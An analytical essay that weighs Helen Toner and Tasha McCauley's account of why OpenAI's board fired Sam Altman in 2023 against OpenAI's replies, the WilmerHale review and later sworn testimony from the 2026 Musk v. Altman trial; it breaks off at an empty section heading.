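# Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley's May 2024 account of why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

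## OpenAI's board and the firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were losing their seats. Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, gave their reasons in May 2024. On 26 May they published an op-ed in The Economist arguing that the public cannot rely on AI companies to govern themselves. Two days later Toner accused Altman of years of dishonesty in an interview with Bilawal Sidhu on the podcast The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, rejected the account. The dispute depends on what the directors' duties were, which differed from those of an ordinary company board.

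### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and other investors and entrepreneurs founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its backers pledged $1bn, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. But by OpenAI's own count, only about $130m of the pledge arrived, and the most capable AI systems needed far more computing power than the founders had planned for.

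In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company that could take investors' money and offer employees something like start-up shares, while the nonprofit's board kept control. The company capped what investors could earn, at 100 times the investment for the first round, so someone who put in $10m could take out at most $1bn, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's mission came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

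OpenAI set out its mission in its Charter, a short statement of principles. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits everyone. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." (A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest; company directors normally owe it to the company and its shareholders.) OpenAI made a further promise that few ordinary boards could make, which was to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first.

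The definition of AGI mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence covered only technology that came before OpenAI reached it. The directors decided whether and when that had happened, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, published the week after the firing. A handful of people with no duty to Microsoft could therefore limit what Microsoft got for its money. The two companies may later have agreed on a definition that was easier to measure. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a contractual meaning of AGI as a product that generates $100bn in profits.

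Microsoft had invested more than $10bn in OpenAI by late 2023, but neither it nor any other investor had a seat on the board. Fortune (2023) reviewed a map of the corporate structure showing that the nonprofit had full governance rights over the holding company owned by employees and minority investors. One investor told the magazine that nobody had informed the investors of the move against Altman.

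Before the firing, people on the commercial side praised this arrangement. On 10 November, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared OpenAI's nonprofit control favourably with Meta, which he described as controlled by one man. Altman had defended the arrangement to Congress that May, testifying that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former employees who opposed OpenAI's later plan to restructure, quotes this testimony. The signatories also point out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the directors' duty to the charitable purpose. This made the directors accountable to state officials, at least on paper, although investors could not vote them out.

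OpenAI replaced its 2023 structure in October 2025. Under the new terms, set out in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity still appoints the company's directors, but it now holds 26% of the company as conventional stock. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and all stockholders share in any rise in value in proportion to their holdings.

### The six directors

Six people sat on the nonprofit board when it fired Altman. Three ran OpenAI and three came from outside.

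| Director | Position in November 2023 | On the board since | Vote to remove Altman | Seat after the deal of 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, co-founder | 2015 | – | No (regained March 2024) |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair, co-founder | 2017 or earlier | Not at the meeting | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-founder | 2017 or earlier | Yes | No |
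| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | April 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | 2018 | Yes | No |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre | September 2021 | Yes | No |

McCauley had served on the board longer than Toner. She joined in 2018, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*. OpenAI seems never to have announced her appointment. When the board fired Altman, she was an adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Before that she had been chief executive of GeoSim Systems, which built an automated system for modelling cities.

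Toner's arrival was more public. OpenAI announced it on 8 September 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). The announcement described her work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises policymakers on AI, and her earlier job at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She had also studied the AI industry in China. Altman said in the announcement that she brought "an emphasis on safety" that was critical to OpenAI's efforts.

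Four of the board's six members could dismiss the head of a company reportedly worth $80bn because the board made decisions by majority. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority could also add or remove directors. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so a majority was five. Three members left that year and were not replaced: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, in January; the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis in March; and the former congressman Will Hurd in July.

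Loeber, who pieced together the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages the day after the firing, thought Altman's firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. One extra director could not have blocked the decision by voting against it, since four votes are still a majority of seven, but might have argued the others out of it or warned Altman. With two extra directors, four votes would not have been a majority.

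Loeber also questioned how independent the outside directors were. D'Angelo was building Poe, a chat service that partly relied on OpenAI's technology and partly competed with the company. Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that had received most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Loeber did not accuse anyone of acting on these ties, and the filings he collected contain no evidence about motive. If conflicts were the problem, it is a little odd that D'Angelo was the one director who kept his seat.

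### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday 17 November, the board met without Brockman, its chair, as Fan and Nguyen note in a Harvard law journal. OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had led the directors to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as an employee. He quit later that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

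Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had learned of the decision only a few minutes before Altman did. Toner told Sidhu that the four directors expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine them if he got any hint of their plans, so they told almost nobody in advance apart from their lawyers.

The directors were already negotiating with Altman's side on Saturday 18 November, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023).

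On Sunday 19 November, Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters. That night the directors refused to reinstate him. They named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive in place of Murati, who had held the post for two days. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them into a new AI research subsidiary.

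On Monday 20 November, employees circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the firing. They told the board that it was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know*. Published figures differ because the number of signatures rose quickly through the day. Around 500 people had signed at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to people with direct knowledge cited in a Financial Times report that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

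Sutskever was among the signatories. He had voted to remove Altman three days earlier and now wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it. Only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held out, and a person close to the talks said they were prepared to test whether employees would really leave. Investors were meanwhile looking at ways to sue. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit less than a day after his appointment. Nadella said he would support Altman whether he ended up at OpenAI or Microsoft.

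**Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a different board, and by Wednesday the news was widely reported. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would be chair. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, would join him, and D'Angelo would stay. In a later message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman confirmed that Murati would return as chief technology officer and that Sutskever would leave the board. Altman wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever.

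Microsoft ended the week with a non-voting observer's seat on the board. *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, a fiercely critical opinion piece in Scientific American, treats this change as a surrender to investors. The deal did not return Altman to the board.

### Six months with little explanation

The announcement of 17 November accused Altman of failing to be candid but gave no examples. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that the directors would not give specific reasons during the week of the crisis. McCauley made no public comment in the days after the firing. The Economist suggested that the directors may have thought Altman was pursuing new products with too little concern for safety. Reuters linked the firing to a research project called Q*, which was said to solve grade-school mathematics, but other reports soon contradicted that explanation.

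One former director gave a partial answer, saying the decision had been "about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later quoted her in a letter to California's attorney general. Her statement fits the original announcement but adds very little to it. Readers in early 2024 could know that the directors had stopped trusting Altman to keep them informed, but they had no specific incident by which to judge whether the directors were right.

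The usual explanation for the silence is legal caution. OpenAI's new board had commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and Sidhu says in his introduction to the interview that Toner "was advised to keep mum" during the inquiry. He does not say who advised her. This explains only part of the silence, because WilmerHale finished in March 2024 and the op-ed appeared about eleven weeks later. Toner had begun to talk by then, at least in private. She gave Sidhu a short version of the story at the TED conference in Vancouver a few weeks before they recorded the episode.

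On 8 March, OpenAI (2024) announced that Altman would rejoin the board and that three new directors would be added: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel at Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. With Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the board now had seven members.

Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in mid-May, and Jan Leike left the same week. The two had led the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI systems. Sidhu observed that many of the leaders most concerned with safety had by then quit or moved to other teams. Of the four board members who had voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo still held a position at OpenAI when the op-ed came out on 26 May.

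## What Toner and McCauley alleged and how OpenAI replied

Six months after the board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid," no example had been made public. Toner and McCauley made general charges in their joint op-ed, and Toner alone gave examples, in the interview. She had recorded it a few weeks before its release, according to a post of hers that appears in Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Her account of the firing takes up only the first part of the 40-minute episode, most of which is about AI policy.

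### The charges in the op-ed

Toner and McCauley said the board fired Altman to try to "salvage" OpenAI's system of self-governance. Editor & Publisher's *Former OpenAI execs call out the company's lack of transparency* quotes their claim that long-standing patterns in his behaviour had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". This allegation does not depend on whether any particular decision or product turned out badly.

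They added that senior leaders had complained to the board, accusing Altman of creating "a toxic culture of lying" and of conduct that amounted to psychological abuse. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) treats this as the op-ed's own description of Altman, but Toner and McCauley were passing on what others had told them. They could confirm that executives had complained, but that doesn't establish whether the complaints were true, and outside directors presumably didn't witness most of the incidents.

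The two former directors stood by the dismissal. They wrote that the board's job was to supervise OpenAI independently and "protect the company's public-interest mission" (quoted in The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, 2024). They also thought that events since November, including Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, were a bad sign. But they did not identify the key decisions, safety protocols or senior leaders they referred to, so nobody outside OpenAI could check their allegations from the op-ed alone.

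### Toner's four examples

Toner was more specific on The TED AI Show, where she told Sidhu that Altman had for years made the board's job very difficult by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board". Outright lying is the most serious of these accusations, and not all of her examples support it. She said she could not share every example but did not explain why.

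The allegation that made the headlines was that nobody told the board in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said. By "the board" she must have meant the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors too and ran the company. She did not say whether Altman had chosen to keep the launch from the others or had simply not thought to mention it, or whether directors normally heard about new products before the public did. The example is evidence of an omission but only weak evidence of dishonesty. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is broadly sympathetic to the old board, did not find it very damaging by itself. In *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, he calls it a serious failure of process but points out that the launch was fairly quiet and that no one foresaw the reaction.

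Her second example concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman legally owned until 2024. Toner said Altman had not told the board he owned it, even though he kept presenting himself as an independent director with "no financial interest in the company". His independence mattered because OpenAI's rules restricted directors with a financial stake. Mowshowitz thought this could be "a huge deal to hide from the board".

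Toner did not say that Altman had made money from the fund, or how and when she learned that it was his. OpenAI had already said that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. Much depends on exactly what Altman told the directors. He had testified to the Senate, "I have no equity in OpenAI", which the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus quotes in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. That claim is narrower than the one Toner attributed to him, and owning the fund would not make it false.

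The third example bears most directly on the board's purpose, but it is also the vaguest. Toner said Altman gave the directors inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so they could not tell how well those processes were working or what might need to change. She did not name a process, date an occasion or repeat anything Altman had said. "Inaccurate" can describe an honest mistake as well as a lie. Repetition makes honest mistakes a less likely explanation, though a chief executive who relays what his staff tell him can be wrong more than once.

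Toner accused Altman of lying outright only in her last example. In October 2023 she and her co-authors published a research paper for policymakers that seemed to treat the approach of Anthropic, a rival AI company, more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman was unhappy about the paper, which came out while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating OpenAI's use of data. Toner told Sidhu that the problem was that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to try to force her out, and that the substance of the paper had nothing to do with the firing.

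She did not say what the lies were or which directors heard them. The Wall Street Journal had reported something similar, in a passage quoted by a reader in the comments on Mowshowitz's post. According to that passage, directors discussed their separate conversations with Altman and concluded that he had misled one of them into thinking another wanted Toner to go. He could have done so without saying anything false. Mowshowitz still considers this by far the worst of the allegations, because a chief executive who deceives directors to change the board's membership is interfering with the body that can dismiss him.

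The timing also counts against a popular version of events, in which Altman's anger over the paper set off the firing. Toner placed his campaign against her in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". On her account it confirmed a suspicion they already had. (It also gave her a personal stake in the outcome, which is a reason to want another witness.)

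Toner said that Altman could give an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single incident, but that after years of this, all four directors who fired him had concluded they could not believe what he told them. A board can reasonably lose confidence in someone this way, but the grounds are much harder to convey to outsiders, who had four incidents chosen by one participant and could not judge how many others there were or how good Altman's explanations had been.

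### The two executives

Toner said the directors had been trying to improve matters with better structures and processes when two executives came forward with their own experiences. Most of these conversations took place in October 2023. The executives said they could not trust Altman and described a toxic atmosphere, using the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI, and they saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he could or would change.

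The two executives also sent the board screenshots and other documents that, according to Toner, showed Altman lying and being manipulative. This is the easiest part of her account to check because it refers to records made before the firing, but she did not name the executives or describe any of the documents in the interview. She said the two had "since tried to kind of minimize what they told us", which suggests that they might not back up her account.

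The directors discussed the complaints intensively for several weeks before they decided. Mowshowitz, who accepts most of Toner's story, does not understand why the board didn't get written statements from the two executives or give staff a fuller explanation after firing Altman. He assumes part of the answer is still hidden.

### Taylor's statement and the reply in The Economist

The makers of The TED AI Show sent Altman a transcript and invited him to comment. A couple of hours later, they instead received a statement from Taylor, which Sidhu read at the end of the episode. Taylor was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues". He said the WilmerHale review had concluded that the old board did not act out of worry about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. He added that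 over 95% of employees, "including senior leadership", had asked for Altman to return and the old board to resign, and that OpenAI was focused on moving forward.

In this statement, Taylor did not deny any of Toner's examples. The figure for employees shows how much support Altman had, but most employees could not have known what he told the directors in private. The reference to senior leadership is more relevant, since Toner relied partly on what senior executives had said.

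Taylor and Summers went further in the reply they published two days later, writing, "We do not accept the claims made by Ms Toner and Ms McCauley", in a passage reproduced in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post. They pointed out that the former board had asked them to serve, and that both women had given "ample input" to the review. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "as a research project" to learn how useful its models were in conversation. It ran on GPT-3.5, which had been available for more than eight months.

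This is a fair argument that the launch looked minor in November 2022, but it does not contradict Toner, who had said only that the board was not informed. Marcus, answering an anonymous critic who had made a similar point on X, distinguished the existing model, which programmers could build on, from a chat product for the general public. He thought the board should have known that the chat product was coming. Taylor and Summers did not address the startup fund, the information about safety processes or the alleged lies to other directors.

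They did defend Altman's character. In six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues and consistently collegial with his management team". This first-hand testimony from two experienced people is useful evidence, but Toner's complaint was about earlier years and a different board, and a chief executive who had just been fired for a lack of candour had good reason to be careful with the new directors. The defence also came at an awkward time, because earlier that month Altman had apologised for exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised OpenAI. He said he had not known about the provision and should have.

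Business Insider reported that Taylor and Summers also listed steps the company had taken on safety, including a new safety committee and voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed with their predecessors that AI needs effective regulation, according to The Star.

### The WilmerHale review

Much of OpenAI's defence depended on the review, which began on 8 December 2023 and ended three months later. A special committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired WilmerHale after interviewing several other law firms. Two senior partners in New York, Hallie Levin and Anjan Sahni, led the review, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023).

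Taylor and Summers described commissioning the review as their own first step. The journalist Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, says the departing directors had demanded it as a condition of leaving. Both accounts could be true. If Farrow is right, Toner and McCauley had asked for the inquiry that OpenAI later used to answer them.

WilmerHale's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with executives and with members and advisers of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked into management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board and others that the firm identified itself, so their remit was wide enough to include the executives' complaints. The public received only a summary of a few paragraphs, in OpenAI's announcement of 8 March 2024.

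WilmerHale attributed the firing to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the board and Altman, and ruled out the other motives that Taylor later listed. It also concluded that the board's public post of 17 November, which contained the accusation about Altman's candour, had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". WilmerHale therefore accepted that the directors had given their real reasons, which does not mean it found the accusation true.

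According to other findings, the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address its concerns. The directors had expected that firing him would ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

WilmerHale's best-known finding was that the board acted "within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". One commenter on Mowshowitz's post guessed that lying to a board would mandate removal, and inferred that WilmerHale had found no evidence of lies. That inference is weak, because a board that catches its chief executive in a lie can still decide to keep him. A law firm could use the same words after finding serious misconduct, or after finding nothing worse than poor communication, since boards have wide freedom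 to replace an executive they no longer trust.

OpenAI did not publish the interviews, the documents or any finding on whether Altman had misled the directors in a particular case. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) notes that the company did not explain what caused the loss of trust. A full report may never have existed. In an interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow says he confirmed that WilmerHale's findings were "kept to oral briefings" and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. He contrasts this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies brought down by accounting fraud, which ran to hundreds of published pages. Many legal experts he consulted found the lack of a written report extraordinary.

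Keeping an internal investigation secret is less unusual. When the review began, Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that publicising such an investigation is generally not in a company's interest. Boards like to use law firms for this work partly because attorney-client privilege protects their findings. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said the inquiry felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought the inquiry would help the new board make credible decisions but warned that secrecy could make OpenAI look as though it had something to hide.

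OpenAI may have kept the inquiry's findings to itself because they were legally privileged. Taylor and Summers, who had heard the briefings and could judge for themselves, asked the public to treat the inquiry as settling the matter. Readers of The Economist could not use unpublished findings to check whether Toner was right, so they had to take Taylor and Summers's word for it.

Taylor announced in March 2024 that OpenAI's three-member board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. One of the three was D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman and whom Toner counted among the four who could no longer believe him. His agreement is evidence in OpenAI's favor that its critics tend to overlook. He may have changed his mind about Altman's honesty, or he may just as easily have decided that a company whose staff had nearly all threatened to leave could not go through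 a second firing.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Taylor and Summers mostly answered a claim that Toner had not made. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement". Toner had herself dismissed speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board, and the original announcement was about candour. Marcus therefore calls the reply misdirection. He observes that they did not mention the breakdown in trust, although it was the central finding in OpenAI's own summary.

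He is right about the omission but draws too much from the finding. He thinks it is safe to conclude that Altman's actions played at least some part in the breakdown. That may well be true, but WilmerHale did not assign blame in the published summary. Mowshowitz similarly reads Taylor's first statement as "awfully close to a corroboration" because it contradicts almost nothing Toner said. But a company chair may have many reasons not to argue over details with a former director, and the reply did contain a denial, though a general one.

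The accounts come closest to a real conflict over safety. Mowshowitz says that Toner made no claims about product safety, which is too generous to her side. Toner and McCauley named internal safety protocols as one of two things that Altman's behaviour had undermined, and Toner said in the interview that he had repeatedly misinformed the board about safety processes. If that was among the reasons for firing him, OpenAI's statement that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security is a little surprising.

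The safety charge and WilmerHale's finding can both be true. Directors might think a company's products are safe enough and still fire a chief executive who gives them wrong information about how the company checks them. WilmerHale may also have used "product safety" narrowly, to mean concern about a particular release. On either reading, the charge supports the view that the directors could not do their job, but the finding is evidence against any suggestion that they fired Altman to stop something dangerous.

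The accounts also differ on how the board reached its decision. Toner described weeks of intensive discussion, while WilmerHale found a shortened timetable and no full inquiry. Both can be true, since the four directors could have talked for weeks without investigating. But the board's secrecy left a gap in Toner's argument. She said that Altman always had an explanation for the incidents the directors raised with him, and that they had learned not to believe it. Because they never gave him the chance to answer the concerns that led them to fire him, they could not know whether he had a good explanation for the executives' screenshots.

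By the end of May 2024, neither side had published a document that would let an outsider decide between their accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty again in May 2026, this time under oath.

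## What sworn testimony and documents showed

Much of the missing evidence came out in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over a different dispute. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk had put $38m into OpenAI in its early years and accused the two men of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk's lawyers spent a good deal of time on the 2023 firing because it suggested that the charity could not control its own company.

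Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and lawyers for both sides could question them, so their testimony is better evidence than a podcast or an op-ed. But the jury saw only excerpts, chosen by the lawyers, from the recorded depositions of Toner, McCauley and Murati. Few of the witnesses were neutral. Musk owned a competing AI company and Murati had founded one. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the fight with Altman, who was a defendant. Sutskever had also started an AI company, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These financial ties gave him a reason to go easy on Altman, which makes his criticism more credible.

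Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also limited what the jury could hear. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that a prominent firm had investigated it independently, so OpenAI could not use the WilmerHale review as it had in 2024. The judge excluded a Wall Street Journal article about the firing as hearsay, along with the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted it. She let the lawyers use Toner's answers about the op-ed because Toner had co-written it.

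### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner repeated under oath that she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge. She inferred that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", though the launch alone cannot prove this. McCauley also testified that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch ChatGPT, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

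Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out but had left before the firing, gave a similar account. She said the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern that the launch happened "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company. Her testimony suggests that directors complained about the launch at the time, not only after they had fallen out with him.

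Zilis, however, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Musk's lawyers represented her, and her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. When she recalled messages she had earlier said she could not remember, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy remarked on her "long-lost memories". The judge had already ruled that her relationship with Musk was highly relevant to her credibility.

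As in Toner's 2024 account, the "entire board" can only mean the outside directors. Brockman and Sutskever presumably knew about the launch too, and either could have told the outside directors. The failure was therefore not Altman's alone, although as chief executive he had the clearest responsibility to report to the board. Three former directors now agree under oath that the outside directors heard nothing in advance.

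### The Startup Fund and Altman's financial interests

The best account of how the directors found out about the OpenAI Startup Fund comes from outside the trial, in Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which summarises an excerpt, says that a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund was apparently not paying out to its intended investors. The board then took months to discover that Altman owned the fund. If that is right, he did more than forget to mention his ownership, because the directors were already asking questions. However, Hagey relied on insiders who were not under oath.

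Altman testified that he never received money from the fund. He said he had temporarily been its general partner (the party that legally controls a fund) for tax reasons, because he was the only executive team member without OpenAI equity, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. OpenAI had earlier said the reason was speed. Both explanations can be true, and both make it less likely that he was trying to enrich himself. But Toner complained that he hadn't told the board he owned the fund, and the tax explanation doesn't justify that.

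Altman also conceded that he had an indirect stake in OpenAI through an investment by Y Combinator, the start-up incubator, according to Tech Brew. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, put it to him that he had therefore misled the Senate in 2023 when he testified that he had no equity. The Senate answer can be defended as a statement about shares he held directly. But Toner said he had also assured the directors that he had "no financial interest in the company", which is harder to defend because even a small indirect stake is a financial interest. Her account is still the only evidence that he used those words to the board.

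McCauley testified that directors worried about Altman's failure to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Zilis gave the example of a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. Altman confirmed in testimony that his stake is now worth nearly $2bn, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. He said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. His claim of full disclosure contradicts McCauley's testimony, unless she meant only the startup fund. In the Helion case, at least, Zilis knew enough about his investment to object to the deal.

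### Two safety reviews

Toner gave no example in 2024 of the inaccurate information Altman had supposedly given the board about safety, but Hagey does. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of the excerpt. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. This would be the clearest case of Altman misinforming the board itself, and the committee's records could show how many enhancements it had approved.

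Hagey also wrote the newspaper article that the judge excluded, so the jury could not rely on it. The ruling does not mean that her reporting is wrong. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed the article's statement that he had been waiting until the board's make-up would allow Altman's removal. He corrected its statement that he had expected employees to cheer the firing, saying he had expected only that they would not feel strongly about it. Neither of the two points he checked concerned safety approvals.

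Evidence at the trial covered two other incidents, both involving the Deployment Safety Board, the internal group meant to review risky models before release.

Mira Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When asked whether she understood him to be telling the truth, she answered, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board's review.

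Molo instead contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely saying that it did not need one. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same incident, since Sutskever, in his memo to the board, described a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. Murati is a much better source on whether the review took place, because she was responsible for the model and says she sent it through review herself. Molo's version was a premise that he, as a lawyer, asked an expert witness, the former law school dean David Schizer, to assume was true. The Mendocino Voice (2026) notes that Schizer's role was to say what such facts would mean if Musk's side proved them. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through review.

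Murati's sworn testimony supports the other half of Molo's claim, that Altman gave a false account of the legal advice. But he may have misunderstood Kwon, and Murati had no way to rule that out. Altman also made the statement to an executive, and Murati did not say that he repeated it to the directors. Her testimony does show how wrong information about a safety process could have reached them.

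The remaining incident was in India, where Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI on preparing for more powerful AI, told the jury about it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but thought the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low. The charge against Altman, which comes from Hagey's book, is that he failed to tell the directors about the release. TechCrunch describes the release as one of the red flags that led to the firing, but Campbell was not on the board and could not say what Altman had told it.

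Toner testified that the safety board's review methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests that the directors had reason to ask about them.

### The attempt to remove Toner

In 2024, Toner alleged that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. According to TechCrunch, McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another board member about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Her testimony is better evidence than Toner's account because McCauley knew what she had wanted. However, she could not know first-hand what Altman had said to someone else, and he denied in general terms having misled people.

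Other directors also had doubts about Toner. Brockman testified that he had supported removing her but did not specify a reason, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had discussed her departure with Altman and "at least at one point" expressed support for it. He thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish a paper that praised Anthropic.

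This makes Altman's campaign look less like a personal vendetta, but it also shows why a false report of McCauley's views would have mattered. Removing a director took four of the six votes. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all supported removal at the same time, McCauley's vote would have been enough to reach four. Neither Brockman nor Sutskever said exactly when he held that view, so we know only that her vote could have been decisive.

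OpenAI's lawyer tried to show that Toner had other reasons to favour Anthropic. Sutskever recalled a proposal, made on the weekend after the firing, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. He opposed the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. The talks were extremely brief and ended over practical obstacles. A board that had just lost its chief executive might well consider a merger, and Sutskever said nothing to suggest that the directors had planned one before they fired Altman.

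### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

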